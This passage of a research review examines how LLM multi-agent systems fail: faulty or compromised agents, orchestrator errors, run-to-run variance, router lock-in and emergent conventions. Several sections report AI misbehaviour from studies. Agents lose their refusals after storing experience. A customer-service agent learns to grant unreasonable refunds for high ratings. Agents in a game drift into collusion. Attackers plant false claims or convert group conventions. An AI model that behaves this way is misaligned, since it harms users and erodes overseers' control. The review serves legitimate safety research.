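The best-known test of topology against a faulty agent is by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent unreliable, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting mistakes into its messages. The other agents didn't know. These are the average losses in the version presented at ICML in 2025:

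| Structure | Systems tested | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |
| Flat (all agents talk to each other) | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Linear (a chain) | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |

The conclusion of the same version still gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical structure under the two methods, figures that appear to be left over from an earlier draft.

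Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical systems, but their comparison doesn't separate the effects of hierarchy from those of redundancy. In MAD, two agents debate and a third judges. The faulty agent was one of the debaters, so the judge always had another answer to consider. In both linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code and no other agent produced an alternative. Camel has only two agents, so half the team was faulty. Two of the six systems, one flat and one linear, ran only on programming, the task where performance fell most. The experiments also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

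Code with invalid syntax did less damage than code that ran but did the wrong thing, because other agents noticed syntax errors more easily. In a few cases, an inserted error helped, because one agent asked another to fix the obvious mistake and the second agent also fixed an error that was already there. However, agents in all six systems could accept faulty code if a comment said the bug had been corrected.

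Huang and colleagues then tested two defences, one of which needs no central checker. The "Challenger" tells every agent to question what it receives, while the "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads and corrects all messages. In Self-collaboration, which scored 76.2% on programming without a faulty agent, the results were:

| Defence | Faulty instructions | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 40.9% |
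| Challenger (peers) | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector (central) | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 75.0% | 73.8% |

Peers recovered most of the loss, and neither defence was better in both cases. The agents could evidently have found many of the mistakes from the start, but their original instructions didn't ask them to look. A developer should therefore give each topology reasonable instructions for checking before comparing them.

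Newer experiments also suggest that an error's effect on a team's answer depends on how the agents respond and where the error enters, as well as on the links between them. Yu and colleagues estimated how strongly each agent's output changes when its input contains an error. To predict the effect on the final answer, they multiplied these responses along each path to it and added the results. If every agent passes on half of a distortion, one path through three agents passes on an eighth, and two such paths together pass on a quarter. With three different models, the predicted and measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct prediction that ignored the path.

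The type of failure may explain why hierarchy helped in Huang and colleagues' study but not in Pitre and colleagues'. If one worker is faulty and the rest are sound, a superior can compare their answers. In an ordinary failure, several agents may share the same mistake, leaving the superior with no good answer to choose.

A compromised agent, which an outsider controls or influences, is more dangerous than one that makes accidental errors, because the outsider can choose a false claim that other agents are unlikely to check and place it where many of them will read it. Xie and colleagues found that well-connected agents were the most effective starting points for such claims. In general, the links that let agents share corrections also let them share false claims. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites several earlier experiments in which connectivity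 affected a group's vulnerability to attack. A peer network has no single agent that an attacker must control, but it has more links along which a false claim can spread.

### Losing an orchestrator and losing a peer

An orchestrator that crashes is a single point of failure, but how much a group gains by doing without one depends on whether it has spare agents. Suppose each agent has an independent 2% chance of crashing during a task, and the report needs accounting, news search and writing:

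| Team | Chance that crashes stop the report |
|---|---|
| Three peers, one for each skill | 5.9% |
| Orchestrator and three workers | 7.8% |
| Two peers for each skill | 0.1% |
| Orchestrator and two workers for each skill | 2.1% |
| Two orchestrators and two workers for each skill | 0.2% |

Without spare workers, removing the orchestrator helps only a little. With spare workers, the orchestrator becomes the main weakness, but adding a standby orchestrator helps almost as much as removing the orchestrator. The standby needs an up-to-date record of the task, and the system needs a way to detect the crash and switch to the standby.

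Peers need a similar mechanism. If the accounts agent accepts a task and then crashes, the other agents must notice and give the work to its duplicate. Dochkina's groups recovered from losing an agent, but every agent in those groups was linked to every other. Any shared part, such as a directory of skills or a job list, is a single point of failure. So is the company that runs the language model, if all the agents depend on it.

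An orchestrator that keeps running but gives wrong instructions is harder to deal with than one that crashes. A crash is usually obvious and an operator can restart the program, but a wrong instruction produces a finished report that looks normal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs, of which 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. In one system, CaptainAgent, 20% of the failed runs went wrong at the start because the manager gave the group the wrong task.

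A wrong orchestrator also usually affects more agents than a wrong peer does, because its instructions reach every worker. The error in the shared input that lowered the scores of Yu and colleagues' teams by 16 to 27 points spread in much the same way. Huang and colleagues tested this more directly by introducing faults into either the agent that gave instructions or the agent that carried them out. In Camel, programming scores fell to 25.3% with a faulty instructor and 29.3% with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, they fell to 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty programmer. Scores were lower in both systems when the agent giving instructions was faulty, but the gaps amount to only seven or eight problems out of 164, so they could be chance.

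The checking model gives a rough idea of how reliable an orchestrator needs to be. Suppose it catches 70% of its workers' errors but misunderstands 5% of requests, which always ruins the report. The misunderstandings raise the overall failure rate from 14% to 18%. That is slightly worse than two peers that miss errors independently (17%), but much better than two that miss the same errors (27%). The orchestrator could misunderstand up to 3% of requests before it did worse than the first pair, and up to 14.5% before it did worse than the second.

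This comparison favours the peers because it assumes they always understand the request. In a system such as AgentNet, the first agent can misunderstand the task and pass on the wrong part of it, and no agent has the job of checking the finished report against the investor's request.

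## Variation between runs and drift over time

A test result describes a system on the day of the test. Suppose the company-report team gets the debt figure right in 80 of 100 test reports. An investor who orders the same report twice may still get two different figures. A firm that orders 1,000 reports wants to know whether about 800 will be right. If the team keeps learning from its work, both customers also need to know whether it still behaves as it did in the test.

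Each of these questions can have a different answer. If each of a team's reports has an independent 80% chance of being right, nobody can tell in advance which ones will be wrong, but the number of correct reports in 1,000 will fall between about 775 and 825 in 95% of cases. A perfectly repeatable team, which gives the same answer every time, can still have its average accuracy fall sharply on an unfamiliar kind of company. Either team's behaviour can change once it starts to store new lessons.

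### Running the same system twice

Language models usually pick words with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature, but setting it to zero doesn't make a system fully repeatable. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to differences in how the model provider's servers group requests, spread the load and round numbers. Across three identical runs on a set of database tasks, 21 or 22 tasks had inconsistent outcomes with each of two models, and 7 did with a third.

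*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient. Its developers removed some agents one at a time to see what each contributed. The removed agents act only after the ranking is complete, so any change in the ranking must have come from rerunning the ranking agent. The differences of 1 to 2.5 percentage points across 624 patients were within the range that a rerun produced. In one comparison, the outcome changed for 57 patients (9%), but most of these changes cancelled out in the average. A developer who runs each version of a team only once could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement.

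Some of the variation between runs comes from the language-model judge that scores them. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three complete runs of the same test gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points for two models. When the judge rescored identical recordings three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points.

Similar averages can also hide different behaviour. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs, and inconsistency predicted failure. The experiment used single agents answering questions with simple tools. A group that routes its own work has more points at which runs can diverge. If each of four routing decisions has an independent 90% chance of matching the previous run, the whole route will match about 66% of the time.

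### Fifteen steps from a controller to AgentNet

Peng and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of how decentralisation affects this variation. They tested 15 values of their parameter *d*, from 0 (a central controller) to 1 (AgentNet), with the same model and the same five agents, which differ only in their initial skill estimates. The controller plans the work, picks an agent for each step and reviews the result. AgentNet's experience stays frozen during the test.

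The parameter doesn't measure decentralisation smoothly, because just above *d* = 0.5 the pieces become larger and nearly all of them go back to the controller. Six of the 15 steps therefore form a simpler comparison, in which either the controller or AgentNet does practically all the work, and the request arrives whole, in larger pieces or in small ones. These are the average scores:

| Test | Controller, whole | Controller, larger pieces | Controller, small pieces | AgentNet, whole | AgentNet, larger pieces | AgentNet, small pieces |
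|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 21.7% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 95.3% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 61.9% | 65.9% | 60.0% | 48.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 66.2% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, with experience of it | 70.5% | 84.8% | 83.9% | 64.3% | 58.6% | 83.9% |
| RBench-T (graduate questions) | 55.8% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 55.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
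| SMFR (share-trading sums) | 24.3% | 36.5% | 41.1% | 4.2% | 29.5% | 34.4% |

AgentNet's experience came from BBH questions in every row but the fourth. When the request was split into small pieces, the controller and AgentNet scored within seven points of each other everywhere except on BBH. How the system divided the request often mattered more than which agents handled the parts.

An intermediate value of *d* had the highest average in five of the six settings. There were 13 intermediate values, so the best of them came first partly by luck. Its lead over the better endpoint was about four questions out of 90 on AIME and two or three out of 168 on the first MMLU-Pro setting. The leads in the other three settings were 14 to 17 points, too large to dismiss as luck. But most of that gain seems to come from splitting the request, since scores nearly as high, or higher, were possible with one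 side doing almost all the work. Peng and colleagues also caution that mixing the two forms of coordination may not explain the improvement.

The results also show that an average score on one benchmark can poorly predict performance on another. AgentNet scored 95.3% on BBH but 4.2% on SMFR. Its SMFR score varied little between runs, with three to five correct answers out of 96 each time. A small test on tasks like those in SMFR would have predicted this score better than many repeated runs on BBH.

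### Two results that need explaining

The 74-point gap on BBH between the controller and AgentNet is weaker evidence for decentralisation than its size suggests. The same controller scored 75.0% once something else had split the task, so central control can't be the whole reason for its 21.7%. This particular controller may handle undivided requests badly. At *d* = 0, the request also skips the coordinator that otherwise assembles the final answer, so correct answers in the wrong format may have counted as errors. This is a guess, because the records available for the analysis no longer contain the agents' answers.

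AgentNet had other advantages on BBH. It could look up its own past work on similar questions, while the controller's description mentions only summaries of how well each agent had done. The controller also ran at a temperature of 0.3 and AgentNet at 0, so the two systems differed in more than who made the decisions.

The second odd result is that AgentNet averaged lower on new MMLU-Pro questions after practising on MMLU-Pro questions (64.3%) than after practising on BBH ones (84.1%). The three runs with BBH experience ranged from 82% to 86%. There were only two runs with MMLU-Pro experience, and they scored 46% and 82%, so their average is not close to either score.

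A single faulty run can't explain all the poor results, because AgentNet also did badly in both runs with larger pieces (55% and 62%, compared with 83.9% with small pieces). Closely matching examples may have misled the agents on broad questions, or the stored experience may have triggered a technical fault. Either way, the result is a reason to retest a system after it gains experience, even if the experience looks relevant, but it is not good evidence that relevant experience generally does harm.

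This experience also led the controller and AgentNet to choose much the same agents. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between their choices, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for no overlap, fell from 0.583 to 0.015. Even with similar choices, AgentNet's accuracy on whole requests fell while the controller's rose by four points.

### What two or three runs can show

Peng and colleagues report that results varied more between runs when the system delegated larger pieces of work. The variance was 1.1 times as high on BBH, 1.9 on AIME, 3.2 and 1.2 in the two MMLU-Pro settings, 2.4 on RBench-T and 4.0 on SMFR, where the standard deviation therefore doubled. Their explanation is that a broad piece of work leaves more decisions to the agent that receives it, so a small early difference can lead to a different answer.

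This is plausible, and all six ratios point the same way. But recalculating two of them from the published ranges shows that their sizes mean little. On SMFR, almost all of the extra variation comes from one of the seven configurations with larger pieces, in which three runs got 9, 36 and 40 questions right. Without that configuration, the ratio falls from 4.0 to 0.9. On BBH, the outlier is a configuration with small pieces, and without it the ratio rises from 1.1 to 5.5.

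Future results can also fall outside the published ranges. If nothing about a system changes, a third run has a 67% chance of falling outside the range of the first two, and a fourth has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three, ignoring ties. Operators need many more runs to learn how bad a rare one can be.

### How early luck can decide who gets the work

Bad luck on one task has no effect on the next unless the system retains experience, in which case it can change which agents do the work from then on.

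Suppose agent A succeeds 70% of the time and agent B 80%, but the router starts with estimates of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B and always chooses the agent with the higher estimate. Each failure multiplies the chosen agent's estimate by 0.9, and each success moves it a tenth of the way towards 1. AgentNet would update a skill this way with a decay factor of 0.9.

A gets the first task. If it fails its first two tasks, its estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.54 and then 0.486, so B gets the third. The chance of this is 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If A succeeds on the first task, its estimate rises to 0.64, and it would then take three failures in a row to bring it below 0.5, or four once the estimate has reached A's true success rate. The average wait for four failures in a row is about 175 tasks, although a mixed run with many failures can bring the estimate below 0.5 sooner. Until then B gets no work, its estimate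 stays at 0.5, and the group fails about ten more tasks in every hundred than it would if B did them.

This is lock-in, where the router keeps choosing A and so never gets the new information about B that might change its choice. Identical copies of the group can also end up organised differently. Out of 100 copies, about nine would switch to B after two tasks. Some of those nine would soon switch back, because B has a 20% chance of failing its first task, which would lower the router's estimate for B to 0.45. If the system also deletes weak links, as AgentNet does, an agent that had an unlucky start may not be chosen again.

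Exploration changes this. Suppose the router gives every tenth task to the agent with the lower estimate. After *k* tasks, B's average estimate will be

0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9ᵏ,

which passes 0.7 after 11 tasks, or roughly 110 tasks for the whole group. While the router prefers B, the group succeeds 79% of the time (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70%), compared with 70% if it stays with A. It accepts one extra failure in every hundred tasks to avoid about ten. The router will still switch back to A at times, because its estimates give recent luck a lot of weight.

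Exploration is less useful for a group that will do only 50 tasks, since B would get only five of them. It can also be unwise if a failure is dangerous. Symphony-Coord's bonus for agents the router is uncertain about is more selective than a fixed share, since it shrinks as the router learns.

How often lock-in happens in working systems is unknown. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes routers that gradually come to favour certain agents, and reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in systems that drifted. Those figures come from a simulation that Rath designed, not from observations of working systems.

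### Loss of safety through memory

Experience can change what an agent is willing to do as well as what it is good at. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured this for changes to an agent's memory, tools and workflow, among other things. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, followed up on memory with seven models. These are some of their main results:

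| What changed | Measure | Before | After | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of ordinary coding tasks | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | One agent |
| Memory in AgentNet's format | Unsafe actions in prepared cases | 0% | 71.8% | One agent |
| Memory of harmless web tasks (GPT-4o) | Harmful web tasks carried out | 37% | 50% | One agent |
| Workflow found by AFlow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | Three attempts and a selector |
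| Tools the agent made itself | Unsafe handling of a second task | None given | 65.5% | One agent |

The coding agent in the first row had spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and storing strategies, with no change to the underlying model. The agent's success rate on harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, though it still didn't produce harmful code for many of the requests it no longer refused.

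For the second row, Shao and colleagues gave one agent a history in which a questionable shortcut had earned good ratings. In one case, a medical assistant whose past users had liked being told to breathe deeply gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. The 71.8% is an average over several models, and an instruction to treat memories only as references lowered it to 51.4%. The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the result shows how agents respond to misleading experience, but not how often AgentNet would collect it on its own.

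They also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It stayed safe until round 50, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. Each test used only ten questions, so the rates are rough, but a test at round 50 would not have predicted the collapse. When Shao and colleagues let models retrain themselves instead of adding memories, safety declined more gradually.

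Zhao and colleagues found that all seven models carried out more harmful tasks after gaining experience, even when every stored task was harmless and successful. This happened in both web and household settings, and prompt length did not explain the increase. In a test where the agents kept learning, GPT-4o's rate of carrying out harmful tasks rose from 37% to 51% with experience, but was only 38% when ordinary instructions of the same length replaced it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 17% to 22% with experience and stayed at 17% with the instructions. Retrieving more examples made the effect larger.

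Their explanation is that the stored examples show agents how to finish tasks but not when to refuse them. In the household tests, though, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases arose mainly because the examples had taught the agent to format its output correctly. Previously, the agent had failed at those harmful tasks because of formatting errors rather than refusing them.

Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests. An operator therefore has to track both kinds of error, because a system that refused every request would score very well on safety.

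### Changes to workflows, tools and abilities

AFlow's search used programming problems and rewarded correct programs. It found a harmless-looking workflow that asked a model for three solutions, then had another step combine or choose between them. That step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one. The starting workflow was already unsafe, with harmful requests succeeding 54.4% of the time, and the new workflow raised this to 83.1%. Telling the step that combined or chose solutions to consider safety lowered the rate only to 77.5%.

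A mistake in a tool that an agent saves can cause harm when the agent reuses it. In 25 pairs of tasks, Shao and colleagues first asked an agent for something routine, such as a program to unpack an archive. They then gave it a similar task in which reusing that program could be dangerous, for instance because the archive contained a file designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. The study didn't compare them with agents that wrote a new tool each time, so it's unclear how much of this came from reuse. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* adds that two tools can be safe separately but dangerous together, so checking each new tool alone isn't enough.

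Agents were also poor at judging tools written by others. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models refused to use them in only 7.3% of cases. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised this to 69%.

Ordinary abilities can drift too. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that workflows that evolved on complex tasks got worse at simple ones they had previously mastered. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, found the opposite pattern when they gave agents easy maths problems, which did not need a coding tool, and then tested them on hard ones. After five rounds, an agent trained to use the tool used it on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Similarly, a customer who sent the company-report team only simple requests for a month could weaken its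 habit of checking the accounts.

### From one agent to a group

Most of these experiments tested one agent, and their results don't transfer directly to a group, because a group's refusal rate also depends on how the group handles each agent's refusal. Suppose a group has three agents that decide independently, and experience lowers each agent's refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4%, as in the coding experiment. If a refusal passes the request to the next agent, the group refuses only when all three do, which is 16% of the time. If any agent can veto the request, the group refuses 91% of the time. Agents that share a model or a memory won't decide independently, so real groups may fall between these figures.

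Han and colleagues tested drift in groups of eight agents that could all see each other's past choices and results. In each round, an agent could collude or abstain. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. Abstaining left an agent's capital unchanged, so an agent could expect to gain from colluding only if it thought the chance of success was better than even.

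Training against collusion helped at first, lowering the initial rate from 76.8% to 35.7% when four colluders were enough to succeed. But when only two or four were needed, the rate then climbed over three rounds. In one run, the number of colluders rose from five to seven and then to all eight. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to nearly zero. Shared experience could thus reinforce collusion or remove it, depending on the first results. The experiment used a small model in a game with explicit rewards, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of how likely it is elsewhere.

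Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, followed two small groups for 20 rounds. In one, an agent that wrote questions and another that answered them trained each other. The average harmfulness of their responses to malicious requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. In the other, agents stored summaries of their conversations. Their vulnerability to malicious requests grew more slowly, but their truthfulness fell faster. Both groups became less safe, but the researchers did not compare them with a single agent learning alone, so the decline may have had nothing to do with being in a group.

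Wang and colleagues also claim to prove that a group can't keep evolving in complete isolation and remain safe. The central step of their proof shows that a system with no outside information can't gain information about human standards of safety, but not that it must lose any. To derive a decline, they assume that safe behaviour weakens whenever it is missing from the data the group generates for its own training. This is a reasonable worry about groups that retrain themselves in isolation, but the proof doesn't cover a group that gets regular corrections from people.

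A group that passes a new test may not stay safe. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence about what happens when a system resumes learning after a repair. If the accounts agent's bad lesson has already shaped the news agent's memories, test results could look normal right after the lesson is removed, and the problem could return several tasks later.

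## Group behaviour that nobody specified

A group can develop habits that none of its agents had at the start. Suppose a team of agents working on company reports gradually stops counting leases as debt. No prompt mentions leases, and each agent counts them as debt about half the time when a developer tests it alone, so the rule seems to have formed within the group.

Emergent group behaviour, as defined here, is a regularity in what a group does that no agent was instructed to produce and that testing the agents alone doesn't reveal. Before calling the lease rule emergent, a developer would have to rule out some simpler explanations:

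| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Shared training: the model already prefers to leave leases out | Ask many copies separately |
| A common prompt: its wording favours one option | Reword the prompt and shuffle the order of the options |
| Chance: the agents happened to agree | Repeat the test with new groups |

Three agents that choose independently between two equally likely options will all agree a quarter of the time, but 24 agents will do so only about once in eight million tries.

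### A naming convention among 24 agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran most of these tests in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025. In its naming game, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt lists its last five games but describes only a game between two players, so the agent isn't told that it belongs to a group or that its partner keeps changing.

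Two agents that pick at random will match about one time in ten. But with all four models tested, the whole group came to use a single letter, and with three of them this took no more than 15 rounds of play across the population. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. The researchers rewarded each pair for matching, but they didn't specify that the whole group should agree, or on which letter.

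With the full alphabet, groups always settled on A. This is an example of shared training, because agents with no past games already chose A far more often than any other letter. Ashery and colleagues therefore also used pairs of letters between which a new agent had no clear preference. These are the results for Q and M:

| Model | New agents that chose M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
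| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The bias came from how agents reacted to their past games. After a successful game, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always kept its letter, and after a failure it almost always switched. After two failures, it no longer treated the letters alike. An agent that had first played Q against M, and then M against Q, chose M 55% of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 15% of the time, although it would also have been 55% if the letters were interchangeable. By the third game, this had raised the overall chance of choosing M to 56%. More games then succeeded with M than with Q, and agents kept the letter that had worked.

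Ashery and colleagues report that groups of all four models developed a bias, but the evidence for Claude is weak. Claude groups split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. With the letters F and J, Llama 3 groups split 24 to 16, which is even easier to explain by chance. The unanimous results are much stronger evidence of bias. Biased agreement also appeared when they reworded the prompt and replaced the letters with random strings.

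A single-agent test with no past games would miss the bias, but a more thorough one could reveal it. Ashery and colleagues found the cause by giving one agent every likely history, which a developer could also do before putting a group to work. But this may not predict the group's choice. In their second game, Llama 3.1 agents leaned very slightly towards Q, yet all 40 groups settled on M. To predict the outcome, a developer would also need to know how often each history comes up, which is easiest to find out by running the group.

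### Overturning a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other one. They then looked for the smallest number that could convert the rest:

| Model | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | None needed |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
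| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Earlier experiments with people had put the threshold at about 25%. For these agents, it depends on both the model and the convention already in place. In Llama 3.1 groups, an agreement on Q collapsed without outside pressure. The Llama 3 figures aren't directly comparable with the rest, because those agents remembered only three games and Ashery and colleagues ran only three trials of each kind.

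An attacker who controlled a few agents could use this to change a group's habits. Such a change may be harder to notice than the spread of a factual error, because there is no correct answer to check a convention against. If the company-report agents only need to agree on whether debt includes leases, either rule will work, and a switch matters only to a reader who compares an old report with a new one. The experiment was far simpler than this example. Its four models date from 2023 or 2024, every group used a single model, and any agent could meet any other.

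### Telling coordination from similarity

Agents in a naming game succeed by becoming alike, but other tasks require them to do different things. Riedl tested groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents on one such task. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's numbers and don't know how many agents there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

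Identical agents do badly at this. If the total is 20 too high and all ten agents lower their numbers by 5, the new total is 30 too low. If they all then add 5, the total is 20 too high again. If only four agents had lowered their numbers in the first round, the group would have hit the target.

Riedl's measure comes from a branch of information theory called partial information decomposition. It splits what two agents' choices, A and B, reveal about some outcome T into four parts:

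I(A, B; T) = U_A + U_B + R + S

U_A is what only agent A reveals, and U_B is what only agent B reveals. R, the redundancy, is what either agent reveals on its own. S, the synergy, is what they reveal only together.

For example, suppose two agents each independently choose high or low with equal probability, and the total is right only if they choose differently. Knowing just one agent's choice leaves the chance of success at 50%, but knowing both determines the result, so the one bit of information is all synergy. Now suppose B always makes the same choice as A, and the total is too high whenever both choose high. The agents are then similar but don't complement each other. Either choice predicts the result and the other adds nothing, so the one bit is redundancy.

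Synergy alone doesn't prove coordination, because the two agents in the first case could be tossing coins. Riedl partly addresses this by measuring how well the agents' current choices predict the next round, which coin tosses can't do. He also compares the real records with shuffled ones. In one shuffle, he shifts the agents' records in time, so each agent keeps its own habits but its choices no longer line up with the others'. In another, he mixes up which agent made which choice. If the synergy is just as high after a shuffle, it didn't depend on what the shuffle removed.

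*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes that collective behaviour count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information. This is stricter than the definition used here. A settled naming convention might not qualify, since every agent's letter gives the same information.

### What the prompts changed

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

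The evidence for synergy with the plain prompt is positive but not entirely clear. In one test, only about 3.5% of all the groups showed significant synergy individually, no more than chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Combining the groups, however, gave a highly significant result. A version of the test that corrects for small-sample bias found synergy above zero with every prompt, although the evidence was weakest for the third (p = 0.02).

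The third prompt, which instructed agents to think about the others, had a clearer effect on how the groups behaved. Riedl measured how well the current choices of three agents predicted the group's next error. With the first two prompts, the choices did not detectably predict it. With the third they did, but the most predictive two of the three agents' choices worked as well as all three together. Riedl attributes this to the agents converging on a common expectation of how the group would behave. The agents also differed more consistently from one another, with some habitually guessing higher than others, although nobody had assigned them these specialities.

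None of this significantly changed how often the groups succeeded. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). This fits the idea that a team needs a shared aim and different contributions, though doing well may also raise both measures. Riedl acknowledges that these explanations are difficult to separate and that he used only one task.

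The results also depended on the model. The small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting in both directions. Agents running on Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others would do.

### Strategies passed down through generations

Conventions form within one group of agents, but behaviour can also build up as new agents learn from earlier ones. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which this happened. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each pair, one agent decides how much to give, and the other receives twice that amount. If an agent with 40 units gives away 20, its partner gains 40, so the group is 20 units richer but the donor is 20 poorer. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can gain from its generosity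 only through its reputation.

After the last round, the six agents with the most units survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each writes a modified strategy. This continues for ten generations. The agents know that the best half will survive, but nobody tells them to cooperate. Selection favours agents that accumulate units, so generosity spreads only if other agents reward it.

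Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times with each of three models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three runs and failed to develop in two. With GPT-4o it declined in all five, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash several runs improved before collapsing. The two failed Claude groups started with average donations of 44% and 47%, and the three successful ones with 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum of initial generosity. This is plausible, but even if the starting level made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the two failures were the two least generous groups.

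The Claude groups may have become more generous because of how Claude rewrites strategies, rather than because of selection. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less, so each model may tend to shift strategies in one direction whichever agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they didn't rule this out.

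*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises the experiment for assuming a central source of information about how agents have behaved. The agents had reliable reputations only because a program supplied them, which matters for decentralised systems. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors one past donation instead of a chain of three, cooperation among Claude agents increased less.

### Selection with a control group

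Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added the control that was missing. Their groups consist of 20 agents that run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and do arithmetic for payment. The agents differ only in their prompts. An agent that runs out of money is replaced by a new one, whose prompt is a rewritten copy of a successful agent's. In one market, wrong answers cost money, and in another, tokens do. In the control, there are no payments, and the program replaces two random agents in each round. These are the changes over 25 rounds, averaged over ten runs:

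| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have worked out what the market rewarded. In the second market, accuracy collapsed because working through a sum takes tokens. In the control, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, about half the rise in the first market, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The control also replaced agents more often, so its prompts were rewritten more. Selection clearly had an effect, since both markets ended with accuracy significantly different from the control's.

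This is a change in a population, but it doesn't meet the full definition of emergent group behaviour, because the agents never interact and a test of any one of them at the end would reveal its accuracy. But a test of the first generation would not have predicted the collapse.

### Newer models and larger groups

Newer studies disagree about whether cooperation survives competition. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four recent models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Groups of 12 then evolved, with higher earners more likely to be copied, until one attitude took over.

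When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperation won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. But when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and 10% of moves went wrong at random, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, close to the 67% expected from its starting share alone.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o had come last in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment. The newer model may be more cooperative, but the experiments also used different games and selection rules.

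*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to act selfishly or for the collective good. Users compared their earnings with a random peer's and tended to copy whoever earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone ended up worse off.

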